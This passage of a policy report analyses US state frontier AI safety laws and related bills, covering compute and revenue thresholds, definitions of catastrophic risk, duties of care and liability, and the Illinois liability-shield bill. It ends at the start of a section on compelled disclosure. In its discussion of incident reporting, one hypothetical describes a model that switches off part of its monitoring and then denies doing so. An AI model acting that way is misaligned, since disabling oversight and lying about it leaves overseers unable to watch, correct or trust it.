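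This partly answers the test from 2024. OpenAI will support a state law if other states have similar ones. Lighter terms are only part of the explanation. The enacted laws lack SB 1047's liability rules, which no doubt made support easier, but OpenAI accepted a third-party audit requirement in Illinois that the trade associations were still fighting, and SB 1047 had also required such audits. The elections cannot fully explain the change either, at least not its beginning, because Niedermeyer testified two months before the Bores primary and seven months before the midterms.

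Political pressure may have reinforced it since. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. That month Leading the Future reported no new donations for the previous quarter (Hashim and Irwin 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). After the midterms Hashim predicted that AI companies would keep toning down their opposition to avoid antagonizing the new Congress or a possible Democratic president in 2028.

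There are reasons to be cautious about how far this goes. OpenAI's president is one of the largest donors to a network that wants a federal law to override the state laws OpenAI endorsed. A personal donation is not company policy, but legislators could reasonably wonder which better reflects OpenAI's position. A company can also support aligned state laws while supporting a federal law that replaces them. CCIA, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress opposed the Illinois bill to the end. Leading the Future finished the midterms with more than $20 million unspent and told reporters that it was committed to a "multi-cycle effort" that would continue in 2028.

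## Which developers and which harms the laws cover

A company's duties under the three state laws depend on how much computing power it used to train a model and on its annual revenue. The definition of catastrophic risk determines which dangers the company must assess and report. Critics say these criteria burden start-ups, miss dangerous small models, and use terms too vague to follow. Each complaint is partly right about some version of the text, but not always the version that became law.

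### Compute and revenue

The threshold of 10^26 operations covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which adjust the model's behavior. A model whose original run took 9 × 10^25 operations is below the threshold, but it becomes a frontier model if the developer adds reinforcement learning that takes another 2 × 10^25. Running the finished model for customers does not count. The statutes leave open whether a developer must include the computing power it spent on synthetic data, meaning text that one model generates to train another.

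The laws can apply to a developer before its model is finished. SB 53 covers anyone who has started training a model and "intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

The $500 million revenue threshold applies to the combined revenue of the developer and its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that have the same owner. A small laboratory inside a large corporation therefore counts as large, but a start-up in which that corporation holds a minority stake without control does not. All gross revenue counts, including revenue unrelated to AI. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company's status can change every January.

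Earlier bills used the cost of training instead of revenue. The California Legislature's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), calculated that cost using average market prices for cloud computing. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the first version of the RAISE Act also took a developer's total spending into account.

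| | SB 1047 (2024) | First RAISE text (2025) | The three enacted laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Cost of training the model | Over $100 million | Over $100 million | No condition |
| Models made from another model | Fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing over $10 million | Distillation costing over $5 million | Fine-tuning counts toward 10^26 |
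| Size of company | No condition | Over $100 million spent in total on training frontier models | Over $500 million in revenue, for the heavier duties |
| Damage that counts as a catastrophe | $500 million or more | $1 billion or more | Over $1 billion |

Distillation, which only the first RAISE text mentioned, means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Cheaper computing would have gradually narrowed both earlier bills because of their $100 million cost condition. Below one dollar per 10^18 operations, a developer can cross 10^26 operations for less than $100 million, so its model would have fallen outside the bills. The enacted laws instead widen as computing gets cheaper, because each year more companies can afford to reach 10^26 operations. Their $500 million threshold will also slowly cover more companies because, unlike the dollar figures in SB 1047, it is not adjusted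 for inflation.

A revenue threshold also covers different companies than a training-cost threshold. A start-up that spends $1 billion of its investors' money on training frontier models and earns $50 million would have had full duties under the first RAISE text, but has only the lighter ones under the current text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* concludes that the amendment narrowed the group of developers with additional obligations. That is true for well-funded start-ups, but the current text also covers a company with high revenue that trains a frontier model for $60 million, which the first text did not. The amendment also gave lighter duties to all other frontier developers, who originally had none.

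### A worked example

Engineers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb: six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 50 trillion tokens, comes to:

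6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

That is 20% over the threshold. With 40 trillion tokens the result would be 9.6 × 10^25, just under it, and a modest amount of fine-tuning would push the model over. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those the formula counts only the parameters in use.)

Suppose two developers each train this model. One had revenue of $300 million last year and the other $5 billion.

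| Duty | $300 million developer | $5 billion developer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Basic facts about the model | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Reporting critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| No misleading statements | About catastrophic risk | Also about compliance with its safety framework |
| Whistleblower protection (California, Illinois) | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel |
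| Safety framework | No | Yes |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Ownership statement and fee (New York, Illinois) | No | Yes |
| Yearly third-party audit (Illinois, from 2028) | No | Yes |
| Civil penalties for breaking the transparency and reporting rules | No | Yes |

All three acts impose the duties in the last row on every frontier developer, but their civil penalties apply only to large ones. In California, an employee of the smaller company could still sue over retaliation, but the attorney general could not fine the company under SB 53 for failing to publish its transparency report.

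If a smaller frontier developer's revenue passes $500 million in 2028, it becomes a large frontier developer at the start of 2029. Under the Illinois act, it then has 90 days before the audit requirement begins. The other duties of large developers have no grace period, so a fast-growing company would be wise to write its framework early.

### Fine-tuned models and universities

The question is harder for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Suppose one company releases the model in the example, and another fine-tunes it with 10^23 operations, less than a thousandth of the original amount. If the original run counts toward the fine-tuned version's total, that total is also over 10^26, and the second company might seem to have trained a frontier model.

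The definition of a frontier developer supports the opposite conclusion. In California and New York, a company that trains a frontier model is covered only if the company itself has used, or plans to use, enough computing power on it to meet the threshold. The second company has used almost none, so the better reading is that it has no duties. Illinois instead covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". This probably leads to the same result, though the wording leaves slightly more doubt.

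SB 1047 addressed this case explicitly. A company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would itself have become a developer. If the fine-tuning fell below either threshold, the original developer would have had to consider the risks of the modified version. A company that now uses 5 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune someone else's open model would have had duties under SB 1047 but, on the better reading, has none under the enacted laws. The original developer presumably still has to consider foreseeable modifications in its framework, since the laws count releasing a model for others to modify as deployment, but no provision states this explicitly.

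The treatment of universities varies by state. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research. It also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium. A university that sold access to its model would lose the exemption for that activity.

California and Illinois have no such exemption. The Illinois act defines a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental body, so it would seem to cover Northwestern, a private university, but not the state-run University of Illinois. If Northwestern trained a frontier model, its annual revenue of well over $500 million would make it a large frontier developer, and it would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. Legislators probably did not intend this. The case is hypothetical for now because training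 at this scale costs far more than academic research budgets normally allow. California's SB 53 does not define "person", so it is less clear whether the law would cover the University of California.

### Which harms count as catastrophic

Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three definitions of catastrophic risk "virtually identical". To meet a definition, a risk has to satisfy every condition in it, not only the minimum of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Some conditions exclude more than a reader might expect.

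One such condition is that the harm must come from a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to the suicides of 60 users over a year, the total would exceed the threshold of 50, but the deaths would most naturally count as 60 separate incidents. The same goes for a wave of small frauds that together cost victims more than $1 billion. Job losses, discrimination and misinformation are also outside the definition, however many people they affect.

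Under another condition, a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The theft of $1.2 billion from a bank would qualify if a model broke in on its own, but apparently not if a criminal gang used the model as an assistant and approved each step. SB 1047 would have covered some attacks directed by people, because it included cases where a model gave precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure. The condition does not apply to weapons, so expert-level help in making a biological weapon counts even when a human directs the work, as would usually be the case.

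The laws also exclude harm from a model combined with other software, unless the model materially contributed to the harm. Like the exclusion for information available elsewhere, this limits the definition to dangers that the model itself adds.

The definition mainly determines which risks the safety framework and risk summaries must cover. It does not make a developer liable when a catastrophe happens. Under a narrow definition, a developer can therefore leave human-directed hacking out of its framework and still comply.

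### How many models cross the threshold

"Only a handful" of models have crossed it so far, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law firm does not name the analysts behind these figures, which count models rather than companies. A leading laboratory may release several frontier models a year, so 200 models could come from a few dozen developers, and fewer still would have revenue above $500 million.

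Any count is uncertain because many developers no longer disclose their training compute. The transparency reports required by the new laws must list a model's languages and intended uses, but they need not give the number of operations used to train it, which determines whether the law applies. The public has to estimate that number from what is known about the model's size, its data and the developer's hardware, though cloud providers and others who operate computing facilities may be able to check it.

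This matters because developers decide for themselves whether they are over the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the final report of Newsom's working group, warned that earlier AI policy in New York had suffered from widespread "null compliance" when companies alone determined whether it applied to them. The best-known laboratories could not plausibly deny training frontier models, so the problem would be larger for a less visible company near the threshold. Illinois will at least publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed ownership statements, so outsiders will be able to see which companies consider themselves covered.

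### Start-ups and open-source developers

Investors and founders argued in 2024 that frontier AI laws would burden start-ups and people who share their models openly. The argument had some basis in SB 1047. A start-up that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model could have taken on all of a developer's duties, and the bill did not reduce those duties for companies with little revenue.

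The objection largely does not apply to the enacted laws. A start-up that builds on another company's model has no duties under them. One that trains its own frontier model has the same light duties as the $300 million developer described above, mostly to publish facts it would tell customers anyway. The two tiers roughly achieve the aim, stated in a legislative finding in the AGORA text, of avoiding "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

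A weaker form of the objection still holds. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary start-ups may cross the threshold of 10^26 operations, perhaps by the end of the decade if the projections are right. Their duties would still be light, but the laws would then cover companies far from the frontier. Legislators could raise the threshold, but they don't have to.

None of the three laws exempts open models. Developers must publish the same documents whether or not they release a model's weights, and the documents should cost about the same to write. Developers have less control over open models, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot withdraw copies already downloaded. A developer of open models would have to describe its safeguards in a framework while knowing that some users will remove them, which could be awkward. But the laws set no minimum level of protection that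 the safeguards must meet.

Open developers may even have less to do in one respect. California's deadline for reporting an incident runs from the day the developer discovers it, and a developer that cannot see how people use its model will discover fewer incidents, so the state will learn of fewer.

### Whether compute measures danger

The best-known objection to compute thresholds comes from Newsom (2024), who argued in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

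These two complaints call for opposite changes, since the law should cover more small models if they are dangerous but fewer large ones if those doing harmless work need no regulation. A law based on actual risk might in principle do both, but Newsom did not explain how a developer or regulator would measure that risk before training. The commentator thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, objected to regulating uses at all, arguing that nobody could enforce such limits on users, let alone on the systems themselves.

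In his veto message, Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. Exactly one year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the vetoed bill and also applies regardless of where a model is used. The working group may have persuaded him, but more likely the threshold mattered less to him because crossing it now triggered disclosure duties instead of a duty of care.

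Bommasani and colleagues gave the fullest expert treatment of thresholds. They compared four things a law could measure:

- the developer, for example its number of employees;
- the cost of development, including compute;
- the model's capabilities, as shown in tests;
- its impact, for example its number of commercial users.

They recommended starting from the purpose of the law. Tests of dangerous capabilities are the best fit for preventing misuse, but results arrive only after training, and experts do not yet agree on which tests to trust. Impact can be measured only after release. Compute has the practical advantage that developers can estimate it before training, so they know in advance whether they will have duties under the law.

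They also listed its weaknesses. Models for text, images and other kinds of data need very different amounts of compute. Better algorithms achieve the same results with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold goes out of date. Developers increasingly improve results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers, which is not counted in training compute. Training compute also cannot be used to tell how many people will use the model, or for what. They concluded that compute thresholds should not be used alone and work best as a first filter, an easy way to identify developers who may need closer scrutiny. They invited public comments on a draft, and the commenters disagreed about how useful the thresholds were, though all acknowledged significant flaws.

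The state laws partly follow this advice. They use compute to identify developers and revenue to separate out the large ones, which must then define thresholds for dangerous capabilities in their own frameworks. This should work reasonably well for harmless large models, since a developer can test its model and report that it found no serious danger.

Revenue is a more doubtful basis for deciding which developers a law covers. Bommasani and colleagues called generic company-level thresholds "generally undesirable", pointing to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built highly influential models while still small. But they accepted that a revenue or head-count threshold could be appropriate if the aim was to protect start-ups, which was one of California's aims.

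A model trained with less compute than the statutory threshold of 10^26 operations is not covered, even if it would meet the later tests. The report's examples of frontier models in March 2025 included Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb above, a model of that size would need more than 500 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, ten times as many as in the worked example. QwQ-32B was therefore almost certainly far below the threshold, even though these experts considered it among the most capable models of its time.

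The usual reply is that large models reach a dangerous capability before small ones, so disclosure by the leading laboratories gives the public some warning. That seems right for capabilities that come with scale, but it is less reassuring about distillation, which can quickly and cheaply pass a large model's abilities to a small one. The first version of the RAISE Act had a clause on distillation, but the enacted laws have none. A specialized biology model trained on a narrow set of data might also fall outside the laws, because they cover only general-purpose models.

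The California Legislature partly conceded the point, finding in SB 53 that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary. The law already addresses models below the threshold in two limited ways. Developers may voluntarily report incidents involving smaller models, and the whistleblower rules protect employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks from foundation models of any size.

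The European Union's AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, a tenth of the American threshold, but also lets the regulator consider other evidence, including test results and the number of business users. A scientific panel can alert the regulator to risky models below the threshold. This flexibility means a developer cannot be sure in advance whether the rules will apply.

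California chose definitions that give developers certainty, and it will review them every year. By 1 January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, how complex the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Bommasani and colleagues proposed nearly the same three criteria. The department can only advise the legislature, whereas SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute threshold by regulation.

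### Whether the terms are clear enough to obey

Opponents also say that terms such as "catastrophic risk" are too vague to follow. This matters legally because a court can strike down a statute if people of ordinary intelligence cannot tell what it requires. The criticism was fair for parts of SB 1047, which referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number and ended its list of critical harms with "other grave harms" of comparable severity.

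The enacted laws removed the catch-all and replaced "mass casualties" with a specific number, but they still contain terms that are open to interpretation. A risk must be "foreseeable and material", the model must "materially contribute", and help with a weapon must be "expert-level". Courts have long interpreted foreseeability and materiality in other areas of law, but they have no experience with expert-level assistance from a machine. A developer could reasonably be unsure whether that means help that an expert could give or help that an expert would need.

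The uncertainty causes limited problems for most duties, because each company sets its own risk thresholds. A large developer risks a penalty for departing from its framework, but not simply because a regulator would have set different thresholds.

Vague definitions could cause serious problems in incident reporting. Suppose a model that a company uses internally switches off part of its monitoring and then denies having done so, but nobody is harmed. The company has to report this only if the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". One engineer might see a serious warning, while another might see a software agent that was too persistent in finishing its task. In New York and Illinois, the company may spend much of the 72 hours it has to report arguing about whether the incident meets the definition.

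Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting with a narrow, tightly defined set of reportable harms and revising it as reports come in, because broad criteria in other fields had produced too many reports of little value. The injury-based categories in the statutes fit that advice. The deception category is looser, but a stricter one that required an injury would exclude the early warnings the laws are meant to collect. New York's office can clarify the wording by regulation, and published examples of what does and does not count would probably help developers more than another definition.

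## Duties of care and liability for harm

A definition of catastrophic risk determines which dangers a developer must assess, but the three enacted laws mostly let the developer decide how much to do about them. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act did not leave this to developers, which is a large part of why companies fought them. Both sides describe the difference loosely and use "liability" for anything from a fine over a missing document to a billion-dollar judgment after an attack.

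### Four duties that the debate confuses

| Duty | How a developer breaks it | SB 1047 | First RAISE text | Enacted laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | It fails to publish or report, or it misleads the public | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Following its own plan | It does less than its plan promises | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasonable care | It takes fewer precautions than a reasonable developer would, whatever its plan promises | Yes | In substance | No |
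| Strict liability | It causes harm, however careful it was | No | No, though one chart uses the label | No |

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to help make a chemical weapon that injures 200 people. The developer had promised in its published plan to run one brief test for this danger, and it did. It has therefore met its duties to disclose and to follow its plan. But it has probably failed to take reasonable care if its competitors test much more thoroughly and a fuller test would have revealed the problem. Under strict liability, it would have to pay even if its testing had been the best in the industry. American courts reserve strict liability for a few categories, such as blasting with explosives, keeping wild animals and selling some defective products.

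The duties also differ in when they apply. Reasonable care comes from tort law, the law of civil wrongs, under which an injured person sues after the harm. A legislature can turn the same standard into a regulatory duty that the state enforces before anyone is hurt, as SB 1047 did.

### What SB 1047 required

California's SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care at several points. Before training a covered model, a developer had to adopt a safety protocol that, if it worked, would satisfy its duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause such harm and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It also had to take reasonable care to ensure that the model's actions could be traced to it. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model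 or use it commercially.

The bill listed four considerations for a court deciding whether a developer had been careful enough: the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. None was conclusive. Following a weak protocol exactly would have helped a developer in court, but the court could still have found that it had not been careful enough.

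Critics often said that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* shows that this was wrong even about the bill's earlier text, which required "reasonable assurance" and said that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Brookings thinks the misreading probably helped get "reasonable assurance" replaced with "reasonable care".

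SB 1047 also required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping training of the model and stopping all copies and derivatives under their control. A company that had published a model's weights did not have to disable copies on other people's computers. The protocol had to describe when the company would order a shutdown, and the company had to consider whether one would disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters needed a similar ability to cut off customers who were training or running models there.

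Another dispute concerned lawsuits filed before any harm had occurred. In August 2024, Wiener narrowed these so that developers would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk or threat, according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The final bill did not put the same limit on injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. If a developer skipped its safety tests without causing harm or an imminent risk or threat, the attorney general could not have collected that penalty but could have asked a judge to order the tests.

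This part of the bill was best suited to preventing a catastrophe, since damages paid afterwards do not help people who have died. It was also the hardest to apply, because a judge would have had to rule on a disputed technical forecast without evidence from an actual accident.

### Whether New York's release ban was strict liability

The *Responsible AI safety and education act*, as the New York State Legislature passed it in June 2025, barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It separately required "appropriate safeguards" against such a risk. Gluck's chart comparing the act with SB 53 lists the ban under the heading "Strict Liability". Fisher Phillips' *New York Poised to Enact First of Its Kind AI Safety Law* calls the ban an "absolute prohibition".

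"Strict liability" is mostly the wrong name for the ban. Whether a developer violated it depended on whether the risk was unreasonable, which is also the central question in negligence law, and not on whether anyone was harmed. A developer could release a model that carried some risk if its precautions had reduced that risk to a reasonable level.

The act's definition of critical harm makes the label harder still to defend. When a person misused a model, the harm counted only if three conditions were met:

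- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing it about;
- the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities;
- a different design, better security or better safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

Strict liability would apply even if a developer could not reasonably have prevented the harm, but the last condition rules out liability in that case. Gluck's chart includes these limits but reverses the last one, requiring that the harm could not have been "reasonably prevented".

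The "strict" label is still partly justified, because the ban did not mention what the developer knew or how carefully it tested. Suppose a developer tested a model thoroughly, concluded that it was safe and released it, but later research showed that the risk had been unreasonable all along. Read literally, the ban would have made the release illegal even though the developer did its best. Lawyers call a regulatory offense "strict" when the state need not prove fault, and Gluck may have meant this. A court could have avoided punishing a careful developer by judging the risk on what such a developer would have known at the time of release, as courts do in negligence cases, but the text did not require that approach. SB 1047 had almost the same ban and was unclear in the same way, though one more sentence in either bill would have resolved the question.

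### Whether developers would pay for what users do

The industry's argument against a general duty of care is roughly that developers cannot foresee or control what millions of users do with a model, so a duty to prevent harm would expose them to lawsuits over other people's acts. The industry says developers would withhold models or leave the state to avoid those lawsuits.

In negligence law, harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person would have foreseen its general kind, even without knowing who would cause it or how. A harm can meet this test even though nobody can foresee every use of a model. Researchers at Caltech who opposed SB 1047 called it "virtually impossible" to rule out harm from all uses, and Brookings agrees that it is difficult to find out everything a large model can do. But developers already test for misuse in biological weapons and cyberattacks, and several have warned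 that their own models increase the biological risk, as Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, points out. They could hardly tell a court that such misuse was unforeseeable. They would have a much better defense if nobody in the field had thought of the danger.

Developers also have more control than the argument implies. They choose the training data and the safeguards, and when they run the model on their own servers, they can monitor its use and close accounts. The claim that developers have little control is strongest for open models, but the developer still decides whether to publish the weights.

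Negligence law does not require every possible precaution. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known statement of the test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge left without an attendant. Leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden, B, is smaller than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

When a precaution only reduces the probability of harm, P is the size of the reduction. Suppose better screening of questions about biology would cost $20 million and lower the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point. The expected saving is 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million, so a reasonable developer would pay for the screening. If the screening lowered the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, the expected saving would be $10 million, and the developer could reasonably decline to pay for it.

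Nobody can measure these probabilities well for frontier models. Two honest experts could easily differ by a factor of ten, which would reverse the answer in this example. This uncertainty seems a better argument against a duty of care than the unpredictability of users. When courts lack good statistics, they often look at what others in the industry do, and SB 1047 would have let them compare developers' protocols.

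The claim about lawsuits over other people's acts is partly right. A person suing for negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury led to actual damage. If a criminal who got instructions from an AI model would otherwise have found the same ones in a library, the developer's carelessness did not cause the injury and the lawsuit fails.

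But someone else's misconduct does not automatically protect a defendant from liability. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road, and its driver died. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because the contest made this kind of driving foreseeable.

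Courts are more reluctant to impose a duty of care when the other person commits a deliberate crime. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that, in marketing their products, handgun makers did not owe a duty of care to people whom criminals had shot with illegally obtained guns. The court thought too many other people stood between the gun makers and the victims. An AI developer may be closer to the crime than a gun maker, since it often runs the model itself and could have seen the user's conversation. But a developer sued over a user's attack would still have a serious defense based on *Hamilton*.

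The New York legislature dealt with much of this concern before it passed the RAISE Act. The original draft counted harm by another person if the developer had made it "substantially easier or more likely", which could have included almost any useful tool. The legislature replaced that test with the three conditions described above.

People who make this argument also tend to overlook that a developer can have a duty of care without a statute creating one. In *Guide to SB 1047*, thezvi notes that reasonable care is "the default standard in common law", the law that courts develop through their decisions. California's Civil Code has included the general rule since 1872. SB 1047 expressly left all existing duties and remedies in place, as does New York's amended act. Newsom's veto therefore did not free developers from the duty of reasonable care.

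Some legal scholars think existing law can demand even more. Anat Lior of Drexel University, quoted in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), said that fault typically does not matter when a company engages in highly dangerous activities. This rule is called strict liability, and whether courts would apply it to AI development is an open question.

The existing duty has gaps, though. Victims can usually claim damages only after they have been hurt, and courts generally reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. A company also cannot pay more than it owns. A developer worth $50 billion has no more to lose from a $2 trillion disaster than from a $50 billion one, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the larger disaster. SB 1047 would have filled some of these gaps by letting the attorney general act before harm occurred.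 Opponents could fairly call this new legal exposure, even though the bill's standard of conduct already existed in law.

Wiener responded to OpenAI's point about companies leaving California by saying that SB 1047 covered every company doing business in the state, wherever it was headquartered, according to the Longterm Wiki's summary. Ordinary negligence law works similarly, since a company that sells a product in a state can generally be sued there if the product injures someone.

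The prediction that developers would withhold models deserves more weight. The release bans were meant to stop the release of unreasonably dangerous models, so the concern is that developers would also withhold models that are safe enough. They might be too cautious for two reasons. Jurors who have just heard about a disaster may think it was more predictable than it was, and a developer earns only part of the benefit that a good model brings to the public but could have to pay for much of the harm from a bad one. Neither ban took effect, so there is no direct evidence of how large this effect would have been. But developers have repeatedly released models while ordinary negligence law applied to them, which suggests that a duty of care alone does not stop releases.

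### Whether disclosure alone is too weak

Supporters of stronger laws object that SB 53 requires too little. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that it holds companies to their promises without requiring the promises to be any good. A company could say in effect that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks they are unimportant. It could also drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new policy. A developer that discovers a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. The group quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

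The statutes mostly support this. The New York State Senate's text requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles mitigations, so a page that dismissed the subject might not comply, but a detailed description of weak measures would. Nobody has to approve a developer's reasons for changing its framework, and the developer has 30 days to publish them, so it could apparently drop a safeguard and release a model before explaining the change.

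Making promises binding may also discourage companies from making them. A developer that promises five specific tests can break the law by skipping one. A cautious lawyer would therefore recommend promising only "appropriate testing", as a competitor might, because that wording carries little legal risk.

According to the findings in New York's amended act, collective safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. This is a statement of purpose, however, and the section on violations does not mention a lack of due care. That section lets the attorney general seek penalties for missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and departures from the framework.

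Disclosure could still strengthen the ordinary duty of care. If a framework discusses biological weapons, an injured person can use it to show that the developer foresaw the danger. A competitor's stricter framework can show that better precautions were available, and a company's failure to follow its own policy is useful evidence of carelessness. This makes the laws stronger than their critics suggest, but only after someone has been hurt and has sued, so the criticism still applies to how well the laws prevent disasters.

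The usual reply, which Anthropic made in 2024, is that fixed safety standards would be premature. This is a good argument against a statute that lists required tests and safeguards. It is weaker against a duty of reasonable care, because what counts as reasonable changes as researchers learn more, and courts can compare a developer's conduct with the growing record of industry practice in the frameworks that companies must now publish.

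Waiting is also risky. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis of SB 53, warned that a sudden leap in capabilities could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests a middle course, a federal law under which an agency would develop minimum standards from the best practices that emerge from companies' own commitments. States may set such standards first, since Hashim reports in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that after the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, some people were already discussing state safety standards and mandatory outside evaluations of models.

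### The Illinois bill to shield developers

In February 2026, Illinois Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. The bill would have reduced developers' existing liability by protecting them from claims over "critical harms". It defined these as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, resulting from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from a model's criminal conduct without meaningful human intervention.

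To qualify for the protection, a developer had to meet these conditions:

- it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly;
- it had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model;
- it had published a transparency report when it released the model.

The conditions had generous exceptions. A developer did not need to publish the documents if it expected the new model's capabilities and risks not to differ materially from those of a model it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. OpenAI had already signed the European code, so that route would have required little more of it. The act would have lapsed once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

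Recklessness generally means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. The bill would have protected a developer that carelessly failed to notice such a risk, even though ordinary negligence law would hold it responsible. Lior told Munis that the bill set the bar "very low" and that intent would be very hard to prove in a case involving AI. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

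The bill's threshold also meant that victims could have sued a developer for negligence if a terrorist used its model to build a chemical weapon and seriously injured 99 people, but not if the attack seriously injured 100. A liability limit can make sense when potential damages are too large for any company to insure against, but legislators usually pair such a limit with another source of compensation. American law on nuclear accidents, for instance, combines a cap with a fund that the whole industry pays into, whereas SB 3444 provided no alternative compensation for victims.

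OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026, as Quartz (2026) and Munis reported. A spokesperson said its approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstated the bill's reach, since the shield did not cover smaller harms or reckless conduct. Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which became SB 315.

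OpenAI changed course in May, when Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes her as saying that OpenAI had backed the bill because it helped to coordinate safety rules with emerging national standards. She said some people had mistaken the company's silence on the liability provision for an endorsement.

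That explanation fits poorly with the bill's text. SB 3444 required publication of a safety protocol and a transparency report only as a condition for receiving the shield, so without the shield the bill would have had almost no effect. Transformer also reported that Cunningham had described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI". It seems more likely that OpenAI accepted the shield in April and gave it up after the public criticism. In the same testimony, OpenAI endorsed SB 315, which contains no such protection, so its position changed in substance and not only in wording.

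The Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times and then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May without a vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Pritzker signed SB 315 six weeks later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), which Senator Rachel Ventura introduced the day after Cunningham filed his bill, took the opposite approach and set out rules for suing AI developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings.

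## Required disclosure and the First Amendment

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers mainly by requiring them to publish documents. This approach avoids imposing a statutory duty of care, but it raises a constitutional problem that such a duty mostly would not, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. A company that objects to compelled speech can sue in federal court, usually asking first for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues.

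### How courts review compelled speech

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that the outcome of a First Amendment challenge often depends on which of three tests a court applies.

| Test | When it applies | What the state must show |
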